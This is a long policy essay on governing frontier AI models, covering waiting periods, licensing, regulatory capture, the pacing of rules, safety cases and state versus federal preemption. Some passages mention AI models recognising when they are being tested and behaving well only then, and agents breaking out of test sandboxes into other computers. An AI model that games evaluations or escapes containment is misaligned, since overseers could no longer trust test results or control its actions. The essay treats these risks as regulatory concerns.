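In November Amodei proposed a restriction that would apply whether or not anyone had found a danger. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors faster and faster with little human involvement. Amodei lists such a "speed limit" among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and government involvement in setting the pace of frontier development, including a power to block risky training.

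The wait would matter more as development sped up. If a company needs six months to build each new model, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a third. If AI one day cuts the work to 10 days, the company could produce 36 generations a year without a wait, but only about five with a 60-day wait and between three and four with a 90-day wait. The wait would give evaluators time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

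Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In the same example, that wait would still allow about 15 generations a year. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the argument that a company will accept a larger sacrifice if its rivals must make it too.

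Legislators would have to define "much stronger", or a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. They would also have to define "help", because an engineer asking the new model to fix one line of training code is presumably less concerning than a thousand agents designing experiments. Only people inside the company could see which was happening, so enforcing the rule would probably require embedded evaluators.

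A waiting period also doesn't, by itself, give a government the power to stop a model. If a problem emerged on day 59 of Amodei's wait and nobody could extend the wait, the developer could still go ahead. Two older American laws show how to combine a wait with a power to stop. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must usually wait 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can block the trial during that time. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can demand more information or ask a court to intervene.

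### What aviation and drug regulators can measure

Anderljung and colleagues used aviation as a precedent, as did Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Aviation regulators are a good example because they can keep a product off the market, but they know much more about what they are approving than an AI regulator would.

American rules for large aircraft require any failure that would destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody tests a plane for that long, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk to the whole plane. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This works because engineers know what each part does and can usually tell whether two parts would fail for the same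 reason. A neural network has no comparable set of parts with known functions, and a safeguard built from the same model may fail on the same prompt.

A regulator may still fail to act when it has good measurements. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

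Drug approval is closer to AI in one respect, because scientists often don't fully understand how a drug works. But they can give it to randomly chosen patients and compare the results with those of patients who didn't get it. A drug also stays the same after approval and can't detect that it's in a trial, whereas an AI model can change after release and may detect that it's being tested. An AI developer can run thousands of tests, but can't ethically release a model in half the world's cities to see whether biological attacks become more common there.

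Supporters of licensing can reply that the FDA gained its power before it had modern methods. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, about a decade before randomised trials became established. Once companies could not sell drugs without tests, they had a strong reason to improve the tests. This is a fair argument against waiting for perfect AI tests. But a simple animal test would have revealed that the 1937 medicine was poisonous, and no comparably reliable test exists for whether a model would try to escape human control.

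### How often would officials stop the wrong model?

An imperfect test can be useful, but when dangerous models are rare, most of the models it flags may be safe. Suppose 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
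| 20 dangerous models | 18 | 2 |
| 980 safe models | 49 | 931 |

Officials would flag 67 models, of which 18, or about 27%, would be dangerous. With a more realistic 30 models a year, they would flag about two. Over two years, they would stop roughly one dangerous model and three safe ones.

Whether blocking flagged models is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking all of them prevents 18 dangerous releases and needlessly delays 49 safe ones, so it is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If a three-month block costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, the break-even point is about $5.4 billion in harm per dangerous release. Most dangerous models would probably never cause a disaster. If 1 in 100 caused a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm from releasing one would be $10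 billion, and officials should block flagged models. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and they should not.

Nobody knows these figures to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can't settle the policy, but it shows which facts would change the answer. If 10% of models were dangerous, two-thirds of flagged models would be dangerous, and blocking them would be much easier to justify. If models learned to recognise the test and the test caught only half of the dangerous ones, 17% of flagged models would be dangerous, and ten dangerous models would pass instead of two.

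A second test helps a great deal if its errors differ from those of the first. Retesting the 67 flagged models with the same accuracy would leave about 16 dangerous models and 2 or 3 safe ones blocked, so 87% of the blocked models would be dangerous. It would also wrongly clear about two more dangerous models. This favours a short suspension and a careful second test after the first bad result, rather than a long ban based on one test. The benefit would be smaller if both teams used similar methods and the model fooled them in the same way.

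Licensing adds another cost, because the 933 models that pass must also wait. If testing delayed each of them by 30 days, at the same daily cost as before, the total would be about $620 billion. Licensing would then be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model caused more than about $40 billion in expected harm. Developers could avoid much of this delay by submitting models early, while they prepared for launch. An emergency power has no such cost, but a dangerous model might already be in use when officials decide to stop it.

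On these assumptions, licensing is harder to justify today than an emergency power. It would become easier to justify if dangerous models became more common or could do more harm. People who already expect disasters that could kill billions would consider licensing justified much sooner.

### Would the power serve the public?

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. Established companies care intensely about the rules, while each member of the public has little reason to keep track of them. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline and had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

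David Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). An AI licence could easily work like a licence to fly an airline route, because the largest developers can best afford long test programmes, and officials who had approved five companies might see a sixth as an unnecessary risk.

Size thresholds would protect small companies from some of this, and Anthropic's framework would require officials to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Congress could also forbid the agency to consider how many competitors the market needs. Aviation suggests that safety regulation can be separated from control over competition, because Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes, in the 1980s while safety certification continued. The remaining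 objection applies mainly to licensing. An emergency power would do little to protect incumbents from competition, since newcomers would need no permission and most companies would never receive an order.

Anthropic's leaked draft also fits poorly with Sacks's argument. A company trying to shut out rivals would want a strong regulator that it could influence, but this draft would have made it hard for officials to stop anybody. Stigler's theory could also explain the draft, since an industry may prefer a weak regulator to a strict one. Either way, the draft is a reason for legislators themselves to define the government's power to stop a model.

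Political abuse is harder to guard against. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee who must consult the department's AI security official but can overrule them. A president could threaten an order to punish a company that criticizes the administration, or withhold one to protect a friendly company. Published reasons and notice to Congress would make this more embarrassing, and a requirement to treat companies equally would give a targeted company an argument in court. But a 40-day suspension during a product launch could do lasting damage even if a judge later cancelled it. The objection about political abuse largely stands until officials are required to get a judge's approval within days. Court procedures don't help much when officials abuse their power by declining to act, although published evaluations would at least let others see that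 there was a reason to act.

Licensing also raises a free-speech problem. American courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission before someone publishes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor must decide quickly and, to block a film, must go to court and prove its case. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to encryption software, ruling that requiring a mathematician to get a licence before exporting source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion, leaving the question unresolved.

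Model weights, which are billions of numbers, are less obviously expression than source code because nobody reads them to learn what their author thinks. Courts have also let governments regulate what software does. An order against a model that can hack into power stations should therefore be fairly defensible. Such orders would be much harder to defend if officials could object to a model's opinions, as President Trump did in July 2025 when he ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI. Legislators could reduce that risk by limiting the power to listed physical and cyber harms. The FRONTIER Act's long wait for a judge would still be a legal weakness if a court decided that releasing a model is speech.

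Stopping a model also delays its benefits, and no procedure can remove that objection. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and one that speeds up medical research could save lives. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter drug rules adopted in 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, with little improvement in their quality. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. But officials do have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed, while the people a delayed model would have helped usually never find out.

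This can make a regulator stricter than the patients it protects would want. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones. In 2019 they calculated that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept a roughly 25% chance of approving an ineffective drug, instead of the usual 2.5%.

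A cancer patient who wrongly gets a useless drug bears most of the harm, whereas a dangerous AI model can kill people who never used it, which justifies more caution with AI than with drugs. A dying patient may also have no other treatment, while someone who can't use the newest model can usually use the previous one. Blocking a model for a month therefore deprives people only of what it would have added to existing models in that time. That loss is modest if the new model is slightly better, but could be very large if it is the first that can do something important.

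## How can rules keep up with capabilities that change within months?

A government with the power to stop dangerous models still has to identify them, and the tests and thresholds it uses go out of date as models improve. Scholars described the underlying problem in two ways long before frontier models existed.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Law usually changes more slowly than technology, a gap that law professor Gary Marchant calls "the pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) describes two consequences: some problems stay under obsolete rules, and others have no meaningful oversight. Frontier AI has examples of both. Increasingly capable models fall below compute thresholds, and the EU's AI Act may not cover models that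 a company never releases.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to AGORA's *EU AI Act*, but could not enforce it against model developers until 2 August 2026, more than five years later. Models improved much faster. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

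The comparison is a little unfair to legislators, because a model's skill at mathematics does not measure how dangerous it is, and some laws are made faster. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI in less than eight months, though postponing duties is probably easier to agree on than imposing them.

Faster legislation would not solve the problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects typically become clear only after people have deployed it widely and built it into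 their lives.

People draw opposite conclusions from the Collingridge dilemma. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) objects to calls to regulate technologies such as AI "early and often". Amodei used the dilemma to defend Anthropic's early preference for disclosure rules, but now worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

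How difficult late control becomes depends partly on how a developer distributes its model. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer within days of releasing them. Few products are as easy to withdraw as a model that stays on a company's own servers, although withdrawal would become harder once hospitals and banks relied on it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a stronger argument for early rules on publishing weights than on models that companies keep on their own servers.

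Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct. For legislators, deciding who may change a rule is therefore nearly as important as the rule itself.

### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule prescribes the equipment or method a company must use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, and often to follow the plan.

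Suppose legislators want to keep AI agents from breaking out of a test and into other people's computers, as happened at Hugging Face. With a technology-based rule, they could order developers to run all tests of hacking ability inside a particular kind of isolated computer system. An inspector could easily check compliance. But if a later model found a flaw in that system, developers would have to keep using it until officials amended the rule. They would also have little reason to invent a better system.

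A performance-based rule might require that agents escape in fewer than one in 10,000 test runs. Developers could use any containment that worked, but the limit would mean something different as models changed. If a typical run grew from an hour to a week, the same limit would be 168 times stricter per hour of work, and perhaps no useful model could meet it. If developers instead ran a hundred times as many short tests, they could meet the limit while a hundred times as many agents escaped. Each escape would also matter more if the agents had become better hackers.

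A management-based rule would require developers to list the ways an agent could escape, choose safeguards, check that they work, and revise the plan for each major new model. This type of rule keeps up best with new capabilities because developers can update their plans without waiting for officials. It fails if a developer reuses last year's list for a model with new abilities and the regulator doesn't notice.

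According to Coglianese and Lazer, technology-based rules suit industries where companies use similar, stable methods. Performance-based rules suit harms that a government can measure cheaply. Management-based rules are most useful when neither condition holds. Frontier developers work in fairly similar ways, but their methods change within months, and catastrophes are too rare for a government to measure safety by counting them. Unsurprisingly, then, the EU and the three US states built their laws around safety frameworks, which are management plans.

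American food regulation shows how such plans can disappoint. In the 1990s, regulators began requiring food companies to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each, and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year. In about half of these inspections, the production line the agency had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors could only review paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

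Meat inspectors had the advantage of being in the plants continuously. But while they could judge whether a plant followed its plan, they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need another five years to review every plan.

An AI regulator would have few plans to read, since there are only about five frontier developers. It could review each plan before a major release, much as Canada reviews fish processors' plans. Expertise is the harder problem. Coglianese and Lazer point out that when only the company can spot a hidden hazard, it also has the best opportunity to leave that hazard out of its plan, and frontier AI developers are largely in that position.

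### Why tests go out of date

Good test results help a regulator judge a plan, but tests also become outdated. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. According to an Anthropic text reposted by 53AI, models in 2024 succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark for reproducing research results, and they had saturated it 15 months later.

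Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a hacking benchmark. The benchmark would be useful to officials when the first model passed 80%. But once every new model scored 99%, officials could no longer use it to tell which one was far more dangerous.

Testers can write harder tasks, but these take longer and cost more. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Paying three experts $100 an hour to each attempt 50 tasks of 16 hours, to establish how long people take, would cost $240,000. With tasks of 160 hours, the cost would rise to $2.4 million, and each task would take an expert four working weeks.

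Tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it hides a mistake, have a different weakness because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. A model may notice that details of an invented scenario don't fit together, or its training data may have included descriptions of similar tests. If it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

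Testers can make scenarios more realistic, look inside the model for signs that it has recognised them as tests, and monitor it in ordinary use. These methods all help, but none gives a regulator a pass mark that will reliably mean the same thing next year.

It is also hard to say how often tests need replacing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A ten-point rise might be a small improvement at one end of an index and a very large one at the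 other. This would make it difficult to write a law, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, that applied only to "much stronger" models.

### Who can change a rule, and how fast?

Governments have several ways to keep a rule current without passing a new law each time.

| Tool | Who can change what | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks | Three to six months for objections, after drafting |
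| Regular review | An agency studies the rules; often only legislators can change them | Usually a year or more |
| Guidance | A regulator explains how it reads the law, but can't add duties | Weeks or months |
| Sunset clause | Legislators must renew the rule or let it expire | On a date fixed in the law |
| Capability trigger | Nobody changes the law; new duties begin when a model gains a listed ability | As soon as someone detects the ability |
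| Safety case | The developer revises its argument, and a regulator accepts or rejects it | With each major model or change |

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold to reflect developments such as better algorithms. It does this through a delegated act, a measure that amends specified parts of an EU law. *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state first. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. If drafting took three months, a new threshold could take effect six to nine months after work began.

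That is fast for legislation, though a developer might release a new model in the meantime. The Commission can use its delegated powers to change which models the main safety duties in Article 55 cover, but only legislators can change the duties themselves. By late July 2026 the threshold was still at its original level.

Regular reviews have so far been less useful than they sound. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review only the Act's banned practices and high-risk uses each year. The Commission need not report on the whole Act, including the chapter on general-purpose models, until August 2029.

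The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May 2026, almost 22 months after the AI Act took effect. It drew on 3,791 incidents from a period that ended in May 2025. The Commission identified one potential gap, concerning AI that generates sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented, and thought most other questions needed more experience with the rules. One member state had suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to create or spread harmful malware. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, but flagged it for monitoring. That answer is defensible, but the consultation was about a year old by then, and AI-enabled hacking changes a lot in a year.

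Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency that reviews the law's coverage each year could also use its rule-making power to keep guidance current. Developers would publish risk reports every six months at first, and Anthropic accepts that they may need to report more often if progress accelerates.

Guidance is the quickest for a regulator to revise because it creates no new duties. A company may use a method other than the one recommended and defend it in court. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may treat guidance as binding and lose the flexibility the law gave them. Officials would then have created something close to a rule without the consultation a rule requires.

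A sunset clause pushes legislators to reconsider a rule, but the rule lapses if they don't act in time. In July 2023 a US programme requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism lapsed because Congress had not renewed it, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension. It would be safer to let only the parts of an AI law that date quickly expire, such as a threshold or a list of tests. If a lower compute threshold automatically replaced an expired one, large developers would have a reason to want Congress to finish its review on time.

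Legislators can also write duties in advance that apply once a model has a particular ability. Companies already do this in their safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. A statute could, for example, require stronger protection for a model's weights as soon as the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The requirement would take effect without a committee meeting, but someone would still have to decide whether the model had that ability. The developer usually has the best evidence for that decision, but it also has the most to lose if the answer is yes.

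### Making the developer argue that a model is safe

A safety case is a company's argument, supported by evidence, that its product is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator asks for this argument instead of setting the usual list of tests for the company to pass. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators cannot run a platform until the regulator has accepted their safety case.

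In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four ways to argue that an AI model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would not try, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests, but also the first to fail as models improve. A developer that had relied on it would then have to show that its safeguards worked, and the law would not have to change.

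This makes safety cases the most adaptable of these tools, and OpenAI has begun to use them voluntarily. But they still depend on a reader who can find their flaws. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane that had flown for decades must be safe.

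The reader of a safety case also needs to see the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests and internal monitoring. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. As models saturate public benchmarks, more of the important evidence will probably be non-public, so a regulator that accepts safety cases will need a legal right to ask similar questions.

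### Limits on US agencies

A US agency would find it harder than the European Commission to keep a threshold current. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to the important ones, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, examined 16 major rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, and the quickest about one year. Agencies can skip the comments for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret this exception narrowly.

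The Commerce Department took 11 months to propose the reporting rule for frontier AI that followed President Biden's 2023 order, and the rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order.

Agencies also have less freedom to interpret old laws than they once did. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide the meaning themselves. The case concerned a law that let officials place monitors on herring boats but was unclear about whether the boats' owners had to pay them. Congress could invite a similar lawsuit if it required evaluators inside AI companies without specifying who pays them.

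If Congress told an agency to regulate "highly capable" models, and the agency later decided that these included models trained with only 10^24 FLOP, a developer could sue. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation. But the ruling still lets Congress expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. For example, a statute could set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and authorise the agency to raise or lower it for stated reasons. The judge would then mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within its powers and given a reasoned explanation. Congress can therefore still make AI rules adaptable, but it must specify beforehand which parts an agency may adapt.

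### When flexible rules become weak or unpredictable

In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant prefers to govern AI through "soft law", meaning codes, standards and promises that governments don't directly enforce. Marchant concedes its flaws but suggests it may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Soft law changes quickly, but companies have used that speed to relax their safety frameworks as well as to tighten them, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well a rule keeps up.

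Binding laws can weaken in a similar way if legislators put off defining the important terms. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for this, arguing that whether it can be enforced depends on defining those terms. Each later decision also gives companies another chance to lobby, usually with less public attention than the original bill received. Legislators can make this worse by allowing changes in only one direction, as the FRONTIER Act would with its compute threshold.

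Developers also have a fair complaint about flexible rules, because a company may spend $140 million on a training run and learn near the end that the rules have changed. Large companies can employ lawyers to follow every revision, but a smaller one may avoid building anything close to the threshold. In June, officials restricted Anthropic's models without publishing any criteria, which shows how unpredictable an open-ended power can be.

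Legislators could reduce both problems by putting the safety duty and the method of revision in the statute and leaving the numbers to officials. The compute threshold could, for instance, fall each year by a published formula, much as Anthropic's proposal adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation. An agency could depart from the formula if it gave reasons. Changes could apply only to training runs that began at least 60 days later, so that developers knew the rules before they spent the money. But a model already in training would stay under the old rules even if it turned out far more capable than anyone expected. Officials would need an emergency power to deal with it.

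## Which level of government should set the rules?

If Congress passes a federal law on frontier models, it will have to decide what happens to the rules that California, New York and Illinois already have. Under what lawyers call preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Congress could set a minimum standard and let states require more, or set a standard that states can't exceed.

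### What would happen to the Illinois audit?

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous models, would also require yearly audits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these would apply to frontier developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

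Suppose Cedar, a frontier developer, earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development in three years. Elm earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion.

| Developer | If the federal law is a floor | If it is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Illinois audit only | No compulsory audit |
| Elm | Illinois audit, federal audit and continuing assessment | Federal audit and continuing assessment |

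A ceiling would free Cedar from auditing, but Elm would face closer scrutiny than under Illinois law alone. The federal assessors could find Elm's safeguards inadequate even if it had kept every promise in its framework. State attorneys general could also sue Elm under the federal law if they opted in. So a ceiling does not always weaken the rules, and someone worried mainly about the largest developers might accept this one.

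### From a moratorium to a federal floor

In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state laws without setting any federal standard. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most AI-specific laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes the moratorium as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill, and California and New York enacted their frontier laws before the end of the year.

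President Trump then tried to act without Congress. According to CSIS, his December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then. EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot override state law. An agency can if Congress has given it power over the subject, but no statute clearly gives any agency that power over frontier safety.

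The task force therefore needs a constitutional argument. It could argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, but a 2023 Supreme Court ruling made that harder. The Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which were raised in other states. A free speech argument may be more promising against a disclosure law. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The state could reply that the results of a biological-weapons test are facts about a product, whereas a definition of hate speech is an opinion.

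The administration has also pressured legislators directly. A frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. The first detailed bipartisan attempt came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people used the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan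 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office described three states' frontier laws as being "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

The draft satisfied neither side. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum standards set by state laws into a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

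The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, narrowed the preemption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could presumably continue, since it relies on general law.

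Some of the wording is open to dispute in court. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a state could argue that duties it imposed before the federal law passed are not "new". The clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, so California's and Illinois's protections for them would probably survive. It also doesn't clearly cover a duty to have adequate safeguards, so a state might lose its power to require an audit but still try to pass a duty of care like the one in SB 1047. A court could decide, however, that such a duty interfered with the federal scheme.

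Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the clause had no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. There could also be a gap before federal rules are in place, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and assessors, while the section on state laws contains no delay.

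In September the Senate negotiators were also considering overriding state AI laws, Stan reported. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor and opposed any move to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, would set minimum federal standards. In a press release from Jacobs's office, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. By early December Congress had passed none of these bills, so the state laws remained in force.

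### How costly is a patchwork?

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". For frontier safety alone, the patchwork is still small. New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. Where the laws differ, a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, a company that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours will normally also meet California's 15-day deadline.

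The cost could grow quickly if more states required their own audits. If each audit cost $2 million a year, audits for three states would cost a developer $6 million a year, which is 1% of Cedar's revenue. Audits for fifty states would cost $100 million, which is 0.5% of Elm's revenue but a sixth of Cedar's. Congress could avoid most of this cost without a ceiling by requiring states to accept an audit done for another state or for the federal government. Contradictory rules would be a stronger reason for preemption. If one state ordered a company to publish a cyber test and another ordered it to keep the test secret, the company couldn't obey both, however much it spent.

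Developers also don't train a separate model for each state, so California's legislators in effect write rules for people in Ohio who can't vote them out. Federal officials know more about biological weapons and foreign spies than any state agency does. The European Union has largely accepted this kind of argument, and its AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the same matters. But the EU had an EU-wide law ready to apply, while Congress has spent more than a year debating what would replace the state laws.

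People who want to keep the state laws value them partly as experiments. CSIS describes the states as test beds, where the strictest bills have failed and more modest ones have become law. California's legislators added an outside-evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so Illinois will be the first state to test compulsory audits. If Congress imposed a ceiling in 2027, nobody would see the results. Those results could show whether auditors find violations and whether companies replace strict auditors. They would not show which state's rules prevent more catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare and developers will probably follow similar practices everywhere.

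Experience in banking suggests that replacing state rules with weaker federal ones can increase risk. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state laws against predatory lending. Lei Ding and colleagues later found evidence that, in states with strong laws, these banks' mortgages became riskier relative to those of lenders that still had to obey the state laws. This is one case from another industry, and it provides little evidence about what would happen under a strong federal law.

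Congress could also limit how many sets of rules AI developers face, as it did for carmakers. Since 1967, federal law has let California seek permission to set stricter emissions standards for new cars, and it later allowed other states to adopt California's standards. Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of rules. The arrangement depends on continued political support, however, and in 2025 Congress and the president revoked several of California's permissions.

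Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would itself allow preemption, but only after Congress had created a strong federal system, and only for the specific functions that system performed, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Companies that complied could still be sued under state law. This seems a reasonable condition for any ceiling, provided states keep enforcing their own rules until federal officials are ready to take over. Illinois would then give up its audit only when a comparable federal one had begun, so Cedar would remain subject to an audit.

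### Rules in South Korea, China and Britain

Even a strong federal law would directly bind only companies within reach of American courts. Governments usually extend their rules to foreign developers by making compliance a condition of doing business in the country. The EU's AI Act works this way, and so does South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 of the Korean law covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

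Article 32 of the Korean law comes closest to a frontier safety law. It applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a developer that has spent $140 million on a training run, bad publicity would matter far more than the fine. Korea's threshold will also become outdated in the same way as California's.

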